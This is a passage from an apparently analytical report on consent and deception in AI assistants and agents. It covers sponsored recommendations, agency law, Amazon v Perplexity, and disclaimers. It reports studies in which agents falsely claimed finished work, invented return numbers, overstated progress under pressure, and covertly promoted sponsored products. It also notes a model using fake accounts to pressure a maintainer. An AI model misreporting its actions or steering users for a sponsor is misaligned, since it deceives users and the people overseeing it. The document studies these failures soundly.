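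In a second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, but on average, 65% of the time that models mentioned the alternative, they did not make clear that it was sponsored. A customer could check every fact in such an answer and still not know why the model had mentioned that flight.

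*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table is an easy defence against bias, but a user who trusts the assistant has no reason to try it.

The same researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, promoted payday loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Exact percentages in this kind of research warrant some caution, because small technical errors in the team's first attempt to reproduce the tests shifted some results by tens of percentage points.

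An operator could also use its assistant's questions to steer users, a possibility that *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) explored with simulated shoppers. For example, a health assistant that always asks about tiredness and never about bedtime would sell an energy supplement to many users without saying anything false.

### How people's choices shift

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied the effect on real choices. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five recent models. Nobody told the groups described below about the sponsorship beforehand.

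| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

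Participants who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy. Only 22.3% of the group that faced open persuasion said they had noticed any bias. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the chatbot still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did.

These results show that a chatbot can change what people choose, but they are weaker evidence that people would have chosen differently if they had known its motive. In another group, a warning and labels identified the sponsored books, and 55.5% still chose one, compared with 61.2% without the disclosure. That difference could be due to chance. Most of the effect seems to have come from the persuasion rather than from its secrecy.

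Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. But they could only exchange it for a dollar, not another book, so this doesn't show that they would have picked the same book without the sales pitch. The researchers had also chosen the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others, whereas a business would be more likely to promote whatever earned it the most.

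### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google

Advertising in chatbots is now a large business. Ads launched in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In August, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads had annualised revenue of $1 billion and helped pay for the free version. By 21 October, the system covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Google began showing ads in the desktop version of AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December, as Maier and colleagues note.

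According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it labels its ads and tries to keep them out of sensitive conversations, and that the ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If so, they are more like a poster in a doctor's waiting room than a commission paid to the doctor. In the experiments on flights and e-books, the model itself promoted the products. Those experiments show that an operator could have a model do this, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT does.

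Outsiders would struggle to notice if a company crossed that line. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include ads in their answers lowered their scores by only about 2% on some benchmarks. Users therefore cannot rely on a drop in quality to identify a paid answer.

A company can use a conversation with a chatbot to choose ads even when the ads do not affect the chatbot's answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers what a user wants over several messages, then runs an auction among advertisers. A woman who describes her insomnia to a chatbot to get advice may not have agreed to let the company use her description to choose an ad. If she hasn't, the company exceeds her permission by doing so, even if the chatbot's answers are entirely honest.

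### Engagement and habits from training

Making a product hard to put down is more troubling when people think they are getting advice from it than when they are reading a novel. Companies do not normally need permission to make such products, and readers have no complaint about consent when a novelist ends a chapter on a cliffhanger. But if a user asks an assistant built to prolong conversations whether she should see her doctor, it might ask more questions when it should tell her to go.

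Lange distinguishes between the measurements that companies use to improve their assistants. Using evidence that users benefit creates no conflict of interest, and satisfaction ratings are an imperfect measure of that benefit. But if a company tunes an assistant to increase use or revenue, the company's interest affects the advice whenever it differs from the user's. A financial adviser can ask herself what she would recommend without the commission, but an assistant trained on engagement may have no separate judgment to consult. Lange concludes that the company must remove the conflict, stop it from shaping the assistant, or give up the conflicted activity.

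This is a reasonable standard for companies but a poor test of consent. Nearly every business wants its customers to return, and customers also return to businesses that serve them well. If wanting repeat customers invalidated consent, hardly anyone would have validly agreed to use a commercial chatbot. Unless the company knows that its slanted advice hides a danger to the user, her complaint is about relying on that advice rather than about consent.

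A model can also acquire a slant that nobody wanted. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to reward agreement, so models learn to flatter. Lange points out that this happens however the company makes money. If Mara says she is keen to try a supplement, a flattering assistant may call it an excellent idea even if nobody profits from the sale.

It is a stretch to say that anyone has hidden a motive in such a case, since the developer may not know that the model's advice is slanted. Duty-first and awareness-first theorists would disagree about Mara's consent here for the same reasons they disagree when a model invents a licence. A company that discovers the slant and stays silent is much closer to Golde's position, because it is asking for trust while concealing a reason to withhold it.

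### Mara's supplement

Mara's purchase of the supplement is voidable, not void, because the assistant's lie about having no stake hid only a reason to doubt the recommendation. She can cancel if the lie helped persuade her and she was justified in believing it. The operator could reply that the commission was not material, citing the e-book readers who chose sponsored books even when they knew about the sponsorship. But people choose a free novel for pleasure, and they have more reason to want disinterested advice about their health. If Mara asked before paying whether the assistant had a stake, that would be good evidence that she cared about the answer.

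If the assistant had said nothing about money, she could complain but ordinarily couldn't cancel the purchase, since sellers don't have to volunteer what they earn. She would have a better case for cancelling if a court accepted that the operator had undertaken to give her impartial health advice. A separate supplement company that knew nothing of the lie might be able to hold her to the sale once it had sent the bottle. But if it paid the operator for each sale, it would be harder for it to claim to be an innocent third party.

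*Moore* is more relevant to Mara's medical records than to the supplement. If the operator wanted the records partly to find customers for supplements, it had a hidden interest when it asked for access, as Golde did when he recommended the operation. Mara may have agreed only because she thought the assistant would use the records for her care. If the assistant also used them to decide what to sell her, it went beyond her permission, and she can object even if a court would not call the operator a fiduciary.

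The commission has less bearing on her other decisions. It invalidates her consent to the change of dose only if the operator knowingly let the assistant recommend a dangerous dose, perhaps to create a need for the supplement. Her permission for the prescription orders remains valid unless the operator also hid that the pharmacy had paid it and she had made clear that she would not use a pharmacy that paid to get her business.

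## AI agents that act on a user's permission

The assistant's fourth and last falsehood is that it will do only what Mara has approved. Unlike her change of dose, the prescription orders need her permission, because the operator's software uses her pharmacy account and money to cancel one order and place another. So it matters exactly what she permitted and whether her permission was valid.

### Authority and scope

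The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. If a woman asks a friend to sell her bicycle, she is the principal, the friend is her agent, and the friend has actual authority to sell it. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* states that actual authority covers what the principal authorises and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The friend can therefore advertise the bicycle and let buyers try it, but swapping it for a scooter is outside the scope of the authority (the range of acts it covers).

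Apparent authority protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal said or did, that an agent has authority. Suppose the bicycle's owner tells a buyer that her friend is handling the sale, but has privately told the friend not to accept less than £200. If the buyer doesn't know about this limit and pays £150, he can keep the bicycle, and the owner's complaint is against her friend. The friend could not have created apparent authority just by claiming to act for her.

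An AI agent is not an agent under agency law because it is not a person. Wu quotes the American Law Institute's summary of the law, which calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Wu concludes that the company behind a program, not the program itself, can hold and exceed delegated authority.

One could instead treat the software as the user's own tool, so that its acts count as hers. This often makes sense in dealings between Mara and the pharmacy, which sees only an order from her account. It makes less sense between Mara and the operator, which writes the assistant's instructions and can change them quickly. If the software orders something she never permitted, it would be odd for the operator to reply that she ordered it herself.

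### Contracts that nobody reviewed

American states have long allowed software to make contracts. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, as enacted in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), provides that the parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Mara therefore can't get out of an order merely because no human reviewed it. But courts use the ordinary rules, not section 14, to decide whether the software went beyond her permission or whether a lie made the contract voidable.

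Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, as reproduced by the West Virginia Legislature, lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose Mara means to order 2 packs from the pharmacy's ordering bot but types 20, and the bot gives her no chance to correct the error. She can undo the order if she reports the mistake promptly, returns the packs and has not benefited from them. The section is harder to use if her own assistant enters the 20, because it was written for errors that an individual makes in dealing with someone else's electronic agent.

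In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades in which programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court ruled that the platform had to honor the trades. To decide whether one side had taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what that side's programmer knew, since the program could only do what he had written it to do. That approach works poorly for language models, because nobody writes their individual decisions in advance.

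In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting that fits AI agents better. Under its rule on unexpected actions, the other party can't rely on what an automated system did if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party should have realised this. For example, a pharmacy that receives an order for 200 packs from a private customer's agent would have to check with the customer. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2026) is also surveying its older texts on electronic commerce, including how many states have adopted them.

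### Three failures

An agent can misdescribe an action before the user approves it, break a condition of her permission, or falsely report afterwards that it complied. These failures have different effects:

| What the agent does | Effect on the user's permission |
|---|---|
| Misdescribes an action before she approves it | Her approval is invalid if the description was wrong about what the action was |
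| Breaks a condition she set | Her permission stands, but the action exceeds it |
| Falsely reports that it complied | Her permission for the finished action doesn't change, but later approvals based on the report may be invalid |

Suppose Mara has told an AI assistant to manage her prescriptions as long as she approves each order. The assistant asks her to approve "the same tablets in a larger pack". She agrees, and it orders tablets of twice the strength. She is in the same position as someone who signs a loan guarantee believing it is a delivery form. Her approval of that order is invalid, but her general permission still stands because she gave it before she saw the false prompt.

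This can be true even if nobody lied. An agent's actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe the principal wants, so it can sometimes cover an honest mistake. If Mara had two regular prescriptions and had asked for "my usual tablets", her permission might cover a sensible guess that turned out to be wrong. But the operator can't reasonably treat her tap as approval of the stronger tablets when its own software described them to her as the same.

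A prompt can also describe the order correctly but misstate a reason for it. If the assistant falsely says that this pharmacy is the cheapest, Mara has still permitted the order. She is then much like a buyer deceived by a third party, and an honest pharmacy that has sent the tablets can probably keep the payment.

### Conditions

Mara might tell the assistant to wait until the pharmacy confirms that the new tablets are in stock before it cancels her old order. If it cancels sooner, it exceeds her permission, even if nobody deceived her and the new tablets arrive before she runs out.

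The English cases on sexual consent support part of this reasoning. In *Assange*, the High Court treated a condition as limiting consent, but the close-connection test restricts which conditions can do so. Agency law needs no such restriction, because the usual consequence is a dispute about money rather than a rape conviction, so there is less danger in respecting people's odd preferences. A principal can forbid purchases on Sundays for no reason, and an agent who then buys something on a Sunday lacks actual authority.

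An agent's task also usually has parts that a court can consider separately. The assistant cancelled the old order too early, but placing the new one was within Mara's permission. But if she had told it to do nothing unless the total was under $40, a higher total would have put the whole transaction outside her permission.

When an assistant breaks a condition of the user's permission, this can be evidence that the permission was never valid. Suppose Mara connected her pharmacy account because the operator promised on the set-up screen that the assistant would ask before every order. If the operator knew that the assistant often skipped the question, it obtained her permission with a false promise. Her permission is then invalid from the start, and every order the assistant places under it is open to objection, including those it did ask her about. If the operator expected the assistant to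 ask and it failed to do so once, only that order exceeds her permission. The operator's test results and logs would be the best evidence of which happened.

### An authorised order and a secret copy

Suppose the assistant places exactly the order Mara approved but, while logged in, also copies her whole medical history to the operator's marketing database. Like the secret video in *BVA*, the copy is a permanent record of something private that she had shared for a single purpose.

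The comparison with *BVA* is less helpful in deciding whether Mara consented to the order. The prosecution in *BVA* had to show that the filming invalidated consent to the touching. Mara doesn't need to show that the copying invalidated her consent to the order, because placing the order and copying the records are separate acts, and she permitted only the order. The supermarket reporters in *Food Lion*, who had permission to be in the stockroom but not to film there, are a closer parallel. Treating the order as void could also hurt Mara, who wants her tablets, and would be unfair to a pharmacy that knew nothing about the copying.

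Another difference is that software has to copy information to use it. A sexual act doesn't require a camera, but an assistant has to load a prescription into memory to check it, and often has to send it to a company's server. Wu argues that a user who asks an agent to buy something plausibly accepts this processing, but not the use of her login for the provider's "own commercial projects". On that view, the operator exceeds Mara's permission when it keeps or uses her records for something other than her order. This seems right, although it will sometimes be hard to decide what the order requires. For example, an assistant may need last year's allergy records to place this week's order, but it doesn't need to put them in a marketing database.

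*BVA* becomes more relevant if the operator built the ordering feature mainly to collect medical records. Collecting the records would then be a central purpose of opening them, as making the video was a central purpose of the touching in that case. Mara would be mistaken about what the operator was doing when it opened her records, much as the internet provider in *Theofel* was mistaken about the subpoena. She could argue that her permission to open them was invalid, not just that the operator exceeded it, though the pharmacy order could still stand.

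### False reports

Suppose the assistant cancels the old order, fails to place the new one, and tells Mara that it has done both. The false report can't invalidate her permission to cancel the old order, because she gave that permission before the assistant made the report. Her immediate complaint is that she relied on the report, so she didn't phone the pharmacy and may run out of tablets.

The assistant's report can affect what she permits next. If she lets the assistant handle all her repeat prescriptions because she thinks the first order went smoothly, that new permission depends on a falsehood about what she was testing. The same applies if she was about to disconnect her account and keeps it connected because of the report.

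A false report can also invalidate a user's approval of something the agent has already done. In agency law, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act, which binds her as if she had authorised it beforehand, but she is normally not bound if she didn't know the material facts. If the assistant orders the wrong strength, reports that it ordered the right one, and Mara replies "great, thanks", she hasn't ratified the mistake.

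*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) explains why users miss false reports. Users see only the final report, not the steps the agent took, so they judge the work by the agent's own account. Fluent reports make this worse because they can look the same whether or not the agent finished the task.

### How often agents misreport their work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how honestly agents report unfinished work. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a company's billing code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to explain how they had done so. All the files fitted within each model's capacity, nothing was broken, and the instructions did not pressure the models to lie. The researchers then compared each final response with a record of what the agent had opened.

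The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. The response was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Just over half of the incomplete reviews were explicitly described as complete, and most of the other misleading responses didn't mention the unopened files.

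The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. A user who approves a software release because of such a review is consenting under the false belief that all the files were checked.

These figures don't mean that an assistant would misreport most pharmacy orders, because skipping one file in a long review is easier than skipping the only purchase in a task, and developers have released newer models since the test. *AgentDecept* (2026), which put agents under pressure, describes failures closer to Mara's case. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota in an email clean-up task, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX met login errors in a task to return a purchase to Amazon, but claimed success and invented return numbers.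 Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a Spotify account, abandoned the removals the user had also requested, and reported only the additions.

Pressure seems to make misreporting more common. *DecepEval* (2026) found higher rates of deception across three kinds of task when the instructions gave agents a reason to deceive. In one example, the agent learned that it would lose marks for honestly reporting that it had not changed some code. It overstated how much it had finished, even though it still understood the defect in the code. An operator that tells its assistant to maximise completed orders might therefore get more false reports of completed orders.

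Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed users' accounts of agents that had failed them and found that 679 accounts (10.3%) described an agent misreporting its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. That percentage is a share of complaints, not of all tasks, and users can complain only about false reports they discover. Smyth and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, not 22.58% of the sessions.

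Developers know that their models can falsely report success. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" in its system cards, the reports published with new models. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it directs, without checking them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work. An operator that builds on these models would struggle to argue that a false report was unforeseeable, even though nobody intended it.

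### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for approval before they do anything important, but this protects users only if they read the prompts. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to an Android app's permissions while installing it. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't measure how many prompts people read, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But people who almost always say yes may stop looking for requests they should refuse.

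A user who approves an accurate prompt without reading it has usually still given permission, because she had a fair chance to find out what she was approving. She is like someone who signs a page clearly headed "Guarantee" without reading it. The operator has a weaker claim to her permission if it shows her forty prompts in ten minutes and its logs record that she approved each one in half a second, because it then has good reason to think she doesn't know what she is permitting.

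Mara tapped yes to let the assistant order her usual tablets, as she had asked. That permission didn't cover tablets of twice the strength, even if she didn't read the false prompt. If she didn't read it, it can't have influenced her decision, so she seems to have no complaint about being deceived. But an unread prompt is also poor evidence that she agreed to anything more than she had already asked for.

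### Amazon v Perplexity

Mara can permit an agent to use her account, but she can't waive other people's rights. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, and no user could have consented to that on the maintainer's behalf. Websites are a harder case, because the user often has permission to use the site and only wants software to do it for her.

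In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon said in the complaint that it had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within a day Perplexity released an update that got around it.

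In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop, relying on an earlier case in which a company needed permission from both Facebook and its users. Under that rule, a customer's permission can't replace the website's. But on 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order without deciding whether the rule is right.

The appeals judges considered who had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the page. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. Because the Act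 applies to persons, the assistant could not be what gained access, "however advanced" it was. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The decision is therefore narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that a court might reach a different result for an agent that runs on a company's servers and contacts the website directly, as many now do. It would be strange if Amazon's permission mattered for an agent on a rented server but not for the same agent on a laptop.

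Wu proposes a test based on whom the agent is working for. A company whose agent carries out a user's instructions would be presumed to share her authorisation under the hacking statute, wherever the software runs, but would lose it by using her session for its own projects. This is a better test than the location of a server, and it would keep a customer's choice of software from becoming a federal crime. But passing it doesn't mean that Amazon has agreed to admit the agent. During argument in the appeal, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", according to a news report on Stockopedia. Whether she may do that depends on the terms on which she received the key. A tenant can usually lend her key to a plumber, but a gym can forbid its members from lending their cards to friends.

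Perplexity's concealment makes its position worse, but perhaps not by much. It declined to send a user-agent string, a line of text that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. An agent that buys a kettle at the listed price does what the business invites people to do, like the undercover restaurant critic in *Desnick*. But Amazon had already refused to admit this agent, so Perplexity was more like a critic who returns in disguise after the owner has banned her.

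MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers worked, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because the ruling depended on how those servers worked.

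Amazon now relies more on contract law. The day before it filed the amended complaint, it began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The appeals court had expressly left Amazon free to regulate access through its user terms. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman points out that relying on these terms could leave users legally exposed instead of the company that made the agent.

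The risk of losing an account gives users another reason to care what an agent tells them. Suppose Mara's pharmacy bans AI agents, but her assistant tells her it allows them. If she then lets the assistant place an order, she has permitted the order but has not knowingly accepted the risk to her account. The pharmacy can still object to the agent even though she permitted the order, and Mara can object that the assistant's operator used her account in a way it had led her to believe was safe.

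## Whether disclosure or a disclaimer restores consent

Operators often point to a notice when their assistant has told a user something false. Suppose the terms of service for Mara's app say that the assistant is software, a line under the chat box reads "AI can make mistakes", and a small "AI" label appears beside the assistant's name, but the assistant tells her it is a licensed human nurse. These notices help the operator only if they corrected Mara's false belief before she gave her permission, or at least gave her a fair chance to correct it herself.

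### What a notice has to do

A notice makes consent valid only if the user sees it before she decides, it corrects the false belief she actually holds, and the system does not contradict it afterwards.

A notice that Mara reads a week after sharing her records can't validate the permission she gave on the first day, just as a clinic can't validate a patient's consent by revealing after the operation that the surgeon was unqualified. But the notice does let her decide again. If she now knows that she is dealing with software and leaves her records connected, the operator has her permission from then on.

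A notice can also be true but irrelevant to the deception. A waiting-room sign reading "Our staff sometimes make mistakes" wouldn't warn a patient that one of the surgeons is an impostor.

The most damaging fault is for the chatbot to contradict the disclaimer. Suppose a garage has a sign reading "All cars sold as seen", but when a customer asks about a particular car, the dealer tells her it has new brakes. She will reasonably trust him over the sign because he was answering her question about that car. Similarly, a user will reasonably trust a chatbot that claims to be human over a general label saying it is an AI.

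Philosophers would disagree about a user who misses a clear notice. On an awareness-first account, she still doesn't know what she is agreeing to, so her consent is invalid, although the operator may have an excuse. On a duty-first account, the operator may have done everything it owed her. The duty-first answer seems better if the notice was hard to miss, much as someone who signs a page clearly headed "Guarantee" has little ground for complaint. That answer is less convincing if the operator can see from the conversation that she missed it.

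### Four kinds of notice

Disclosure in the terms of service is the weakest kind. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a disclosure that appears only in the terms as insufficient, because users often don't read them. Under American contract law, an operator also usually can't rely on a clause in a contract it obtained by fraud. A user who finds and understands the clause isn't deceived on that point, but the operator has no reason to assume that most users do.

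More people will see a fixed line such as "AI can make mistakes", but it is only a warning about accuracy. Mara could believe it and still think she is talking to a nurse who uses AI tools. People also stop noticing a message that never changes, which the Commission calls "banner blindness".

Encountering an error may make users more cautious than a standing warning does. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Users said they became more cautious after getting misleading answers, though some came to trust ChatGPT more once they saw its advantages. The study relied on users' own accounts of their behaviour and didn't test warnings.

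Before a user has shared anything, a label at the start of a chat, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", can correct the belief that a human is replying. The Commission thinks that one prominent notice is enough in most cases, but that reminders are likely to be necessary for health advice, AI companions and vulnerable users. When Thongbue Wongbandue chatted with "Big sis Billie", for example, the opening notice soon scrolled off his screen, and the chatbot then told him that it was real.

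Even if Mara read and remembered a label that identifies the assistant as software, the label would not correct the claim about the nursing licence. She might take the claim to mean that a regulator had approved the software.

A truthful answer to a direct question is best suited to correcting a particular false belief, because the user chooses what to check. But she has to think to ask, and she may do so only after describing her symptoms. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by calling for disclosure whenever the conversation suggests that someone is confused about whether they are talking to an AI, even if they haven't asked. An operator would do best to label the AI early and also answer questions truthfully, since one false answer can undo the label's effect.

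### Whether people act on labels

Labels sometimes change what people do. Early disclosure sharply reduced purchases in Luo and colleagues' experiment on sales calls, but labelling the sponsored e-books made no clear difference in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. The e-book readers still faced the chatbot's full sales pitch, which may have outweighed the labels.

A label should be judged by more than how much it changes behaviour. A reader who notices that a book is sponsored and wants it anyway has made an informed choice. Another reader might choose the same book because she never took in the label. Sales figures would not distinguish the two, so an experiment on consent would also have to ask people what they believed when they chose.

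### How often models give medical disclaimers

AI models' medical answers now rarely include a disclaimer that the model is not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. Explicit disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. Across all years, they were least common in answers about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5%), the kind of question a user like Mara would ask before changing a dose.

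Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models descriptions of mental health cases, worded as if they came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Of 35,055 answers, 11% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was 14% for the patient and relative wordings and 6% for the clinician wording. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

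The two studies used different questions, models and counting methods, so the difference between 0.97% and 11% doesn't show that disclaimers are returning. Both teams also queried the models directly, so they didn't count any notice an app would display around the answer.

Advice to see a professional is much more common. Flathers and colleagues found it in 85% of answers, using an AI judge that detected it somewhat more often than human coders did. This advice doesn't correct a false credential, because real nurses also tell people to see a doctor, so Sharma and colleagues were right not to count it as a disclaimer.

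They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer. That may be excessive for a user who already knows she is talking to software, and the repetition could make her stop reading disclaimers. A model that doesn't mention its lack of a licence hasn't claimed to have one. False claims matter more for consent than missing disclaimers do, but neither team measured how often models make false claims.

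### Fiction and role-play

A false statement deceives nobody if everyone involved knows it is part of a story. If a butler in a murder-mystery app swears to a player that he has served the family for thirty years, she has no complaint when she finds out that he hasn't, because she knew the character was invented and nothing she did outside the game depended on his answer.

Her position changes if the butler asks for her home address so he can send her a clue. Because the address is real even though the butler is fictional, her permission to use it depends on what she actually believes about who will receive it and why.

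Platforms such as Character.AI, which Pennsylvania has sued over a character posing as a psychiatrist, point to notices in their chats that the characters are fictional. Such a notice works well for someone who came for a story, but less well for someone who searched for "psychiatry" because she was depressed, and it may fail completely once the character insists that it is real. A fictional psychiatrist would also claim to be a psychiatrist, so the user can't tell from the claim alone whether the system has answered her or stayed in character.

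The platform can solve this by having the system step out of character when a user seems to want a real answer. The system will sometimes misjudge and interrupt a good scene, but that harms the user far less than acting on a false answer about a medical licence. It should therefore step out of character whenever there is serious doubt about whether the user wants a real answer.

The EU's AI Act has a lighter disclosure rule for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) explains that the fiction must be apparent to the audience, and that full labelling applies if a work is partly informative. This would be a good principle for role-play too. Once a fictional doctor starts advising a user about her own medication, the conversation is at least partly informative.

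But the deepfake rule covers images, audio and video, not ordinary chat. A chatbot character comes under a separate rule on interactive AI, which has no exception for fiction. The company has to tell users that they are interacting with an AI unless this is obvious, and the Commission limits that exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Its examples include characters in a single-player video game where it is clear that nobody else can take part. A role-play site open to the general public would find it much harder to qualify for the exception.

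### Knowing that it is a machine

Some people know that their companion is software and still feel that it cares about them. Labeling it as software doesn't correct a false belief in their case, because they already know what it is.

The media scholar Simone Natale calls the more ordinary ways technology misleads people "banal deception". As Zhan and colleagues explain, it doesn't require the AI to have a goal or reason about what the user believes. It arises from the setting, people's mental shortcuts and designers' use of those shortcuts. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) includes typing dots and empathetic phrases among its examples. Users contribute by bringing the expectations they have of other people. In Natale's words, they "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception".

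Narwane and colleagues hope that recognising this contribution will help users regain control, through education, better tools and audits of long conversations, but they admit that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. It shouldn't reduce the company's responsibility by much. Every confidence trick depends on the victim's willingness to trust people, and a company that adds typing dots to make its software seem attentive has little reason to blame users for responding as it intended.

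Banal deception is also too broad a category for judging whether consent is valid. The most common kind reported by people in Zhan and colleagues' study was the oversimplified answer, which 53.64% had encountered. Few people would say that a simplified explanation of photosynthesis invalidates a user's consent.

In *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked*, Emilia Kaczmarek of the University of Warsaw distinguishes three cases. In the first, a dating-app user flirts with a bot he takes for a woman, and the bot clearly deceives him. Kaczmarek also counts as deceived a man who knows that his AI girlfriend is a bot but not that her affection is a way to sell him a premium subscription or extract his data. A third man knows he is talking to a bot, faces no such scheme, and lets himself enjoy the bot's admiration, so any deception in his case is self-deception.

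Kaczmarek thinks this self-deception can breach a duty to try not to be wrong about oneself and the world. But other values can outweigh the duty, and people who break it rarely deserve condemnation. A lonely man may decide he shouldn't settle for a simulation, but that doesn't entitle his neighbour to tell him so.

The third man has consented to the simulated affection. He knows where it comes from, and he can be moved by it without forgetting that, just as people cry at films without mistaking the actors for friends. The second man has consented to the same affection but not to the scheme behind it. If he confides in the bot about his divorce, the company can't treat his enjoyment of the relationship as permission to sell what he wrote.

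Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, say that a humanlike system makes a "transparent attempt at informed consent" when it keeps reminding people it is a robot. They paraphrase this attempt as "I am a machine, but you may believe whatever you like". They still classify the system's humanlike features as a mild form of deception, and reserve their most serious category for systems that claim emotions or a lasting self.

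They also note Marchegiani's argument that users can go on applying social norms to a chatbot after learning what it is. Some of these habits are harmless, such as saying goodbye before closing the app. Others involve a mistake of fact. A man who knows that his companion is software may still assume that it will keep his secrets as a friend would, even though the company's staff can read the conversation. His consent to the company's use of his messages is in doubt, and an "AI" label wouldn't help because he already knows he is talking to an AI.

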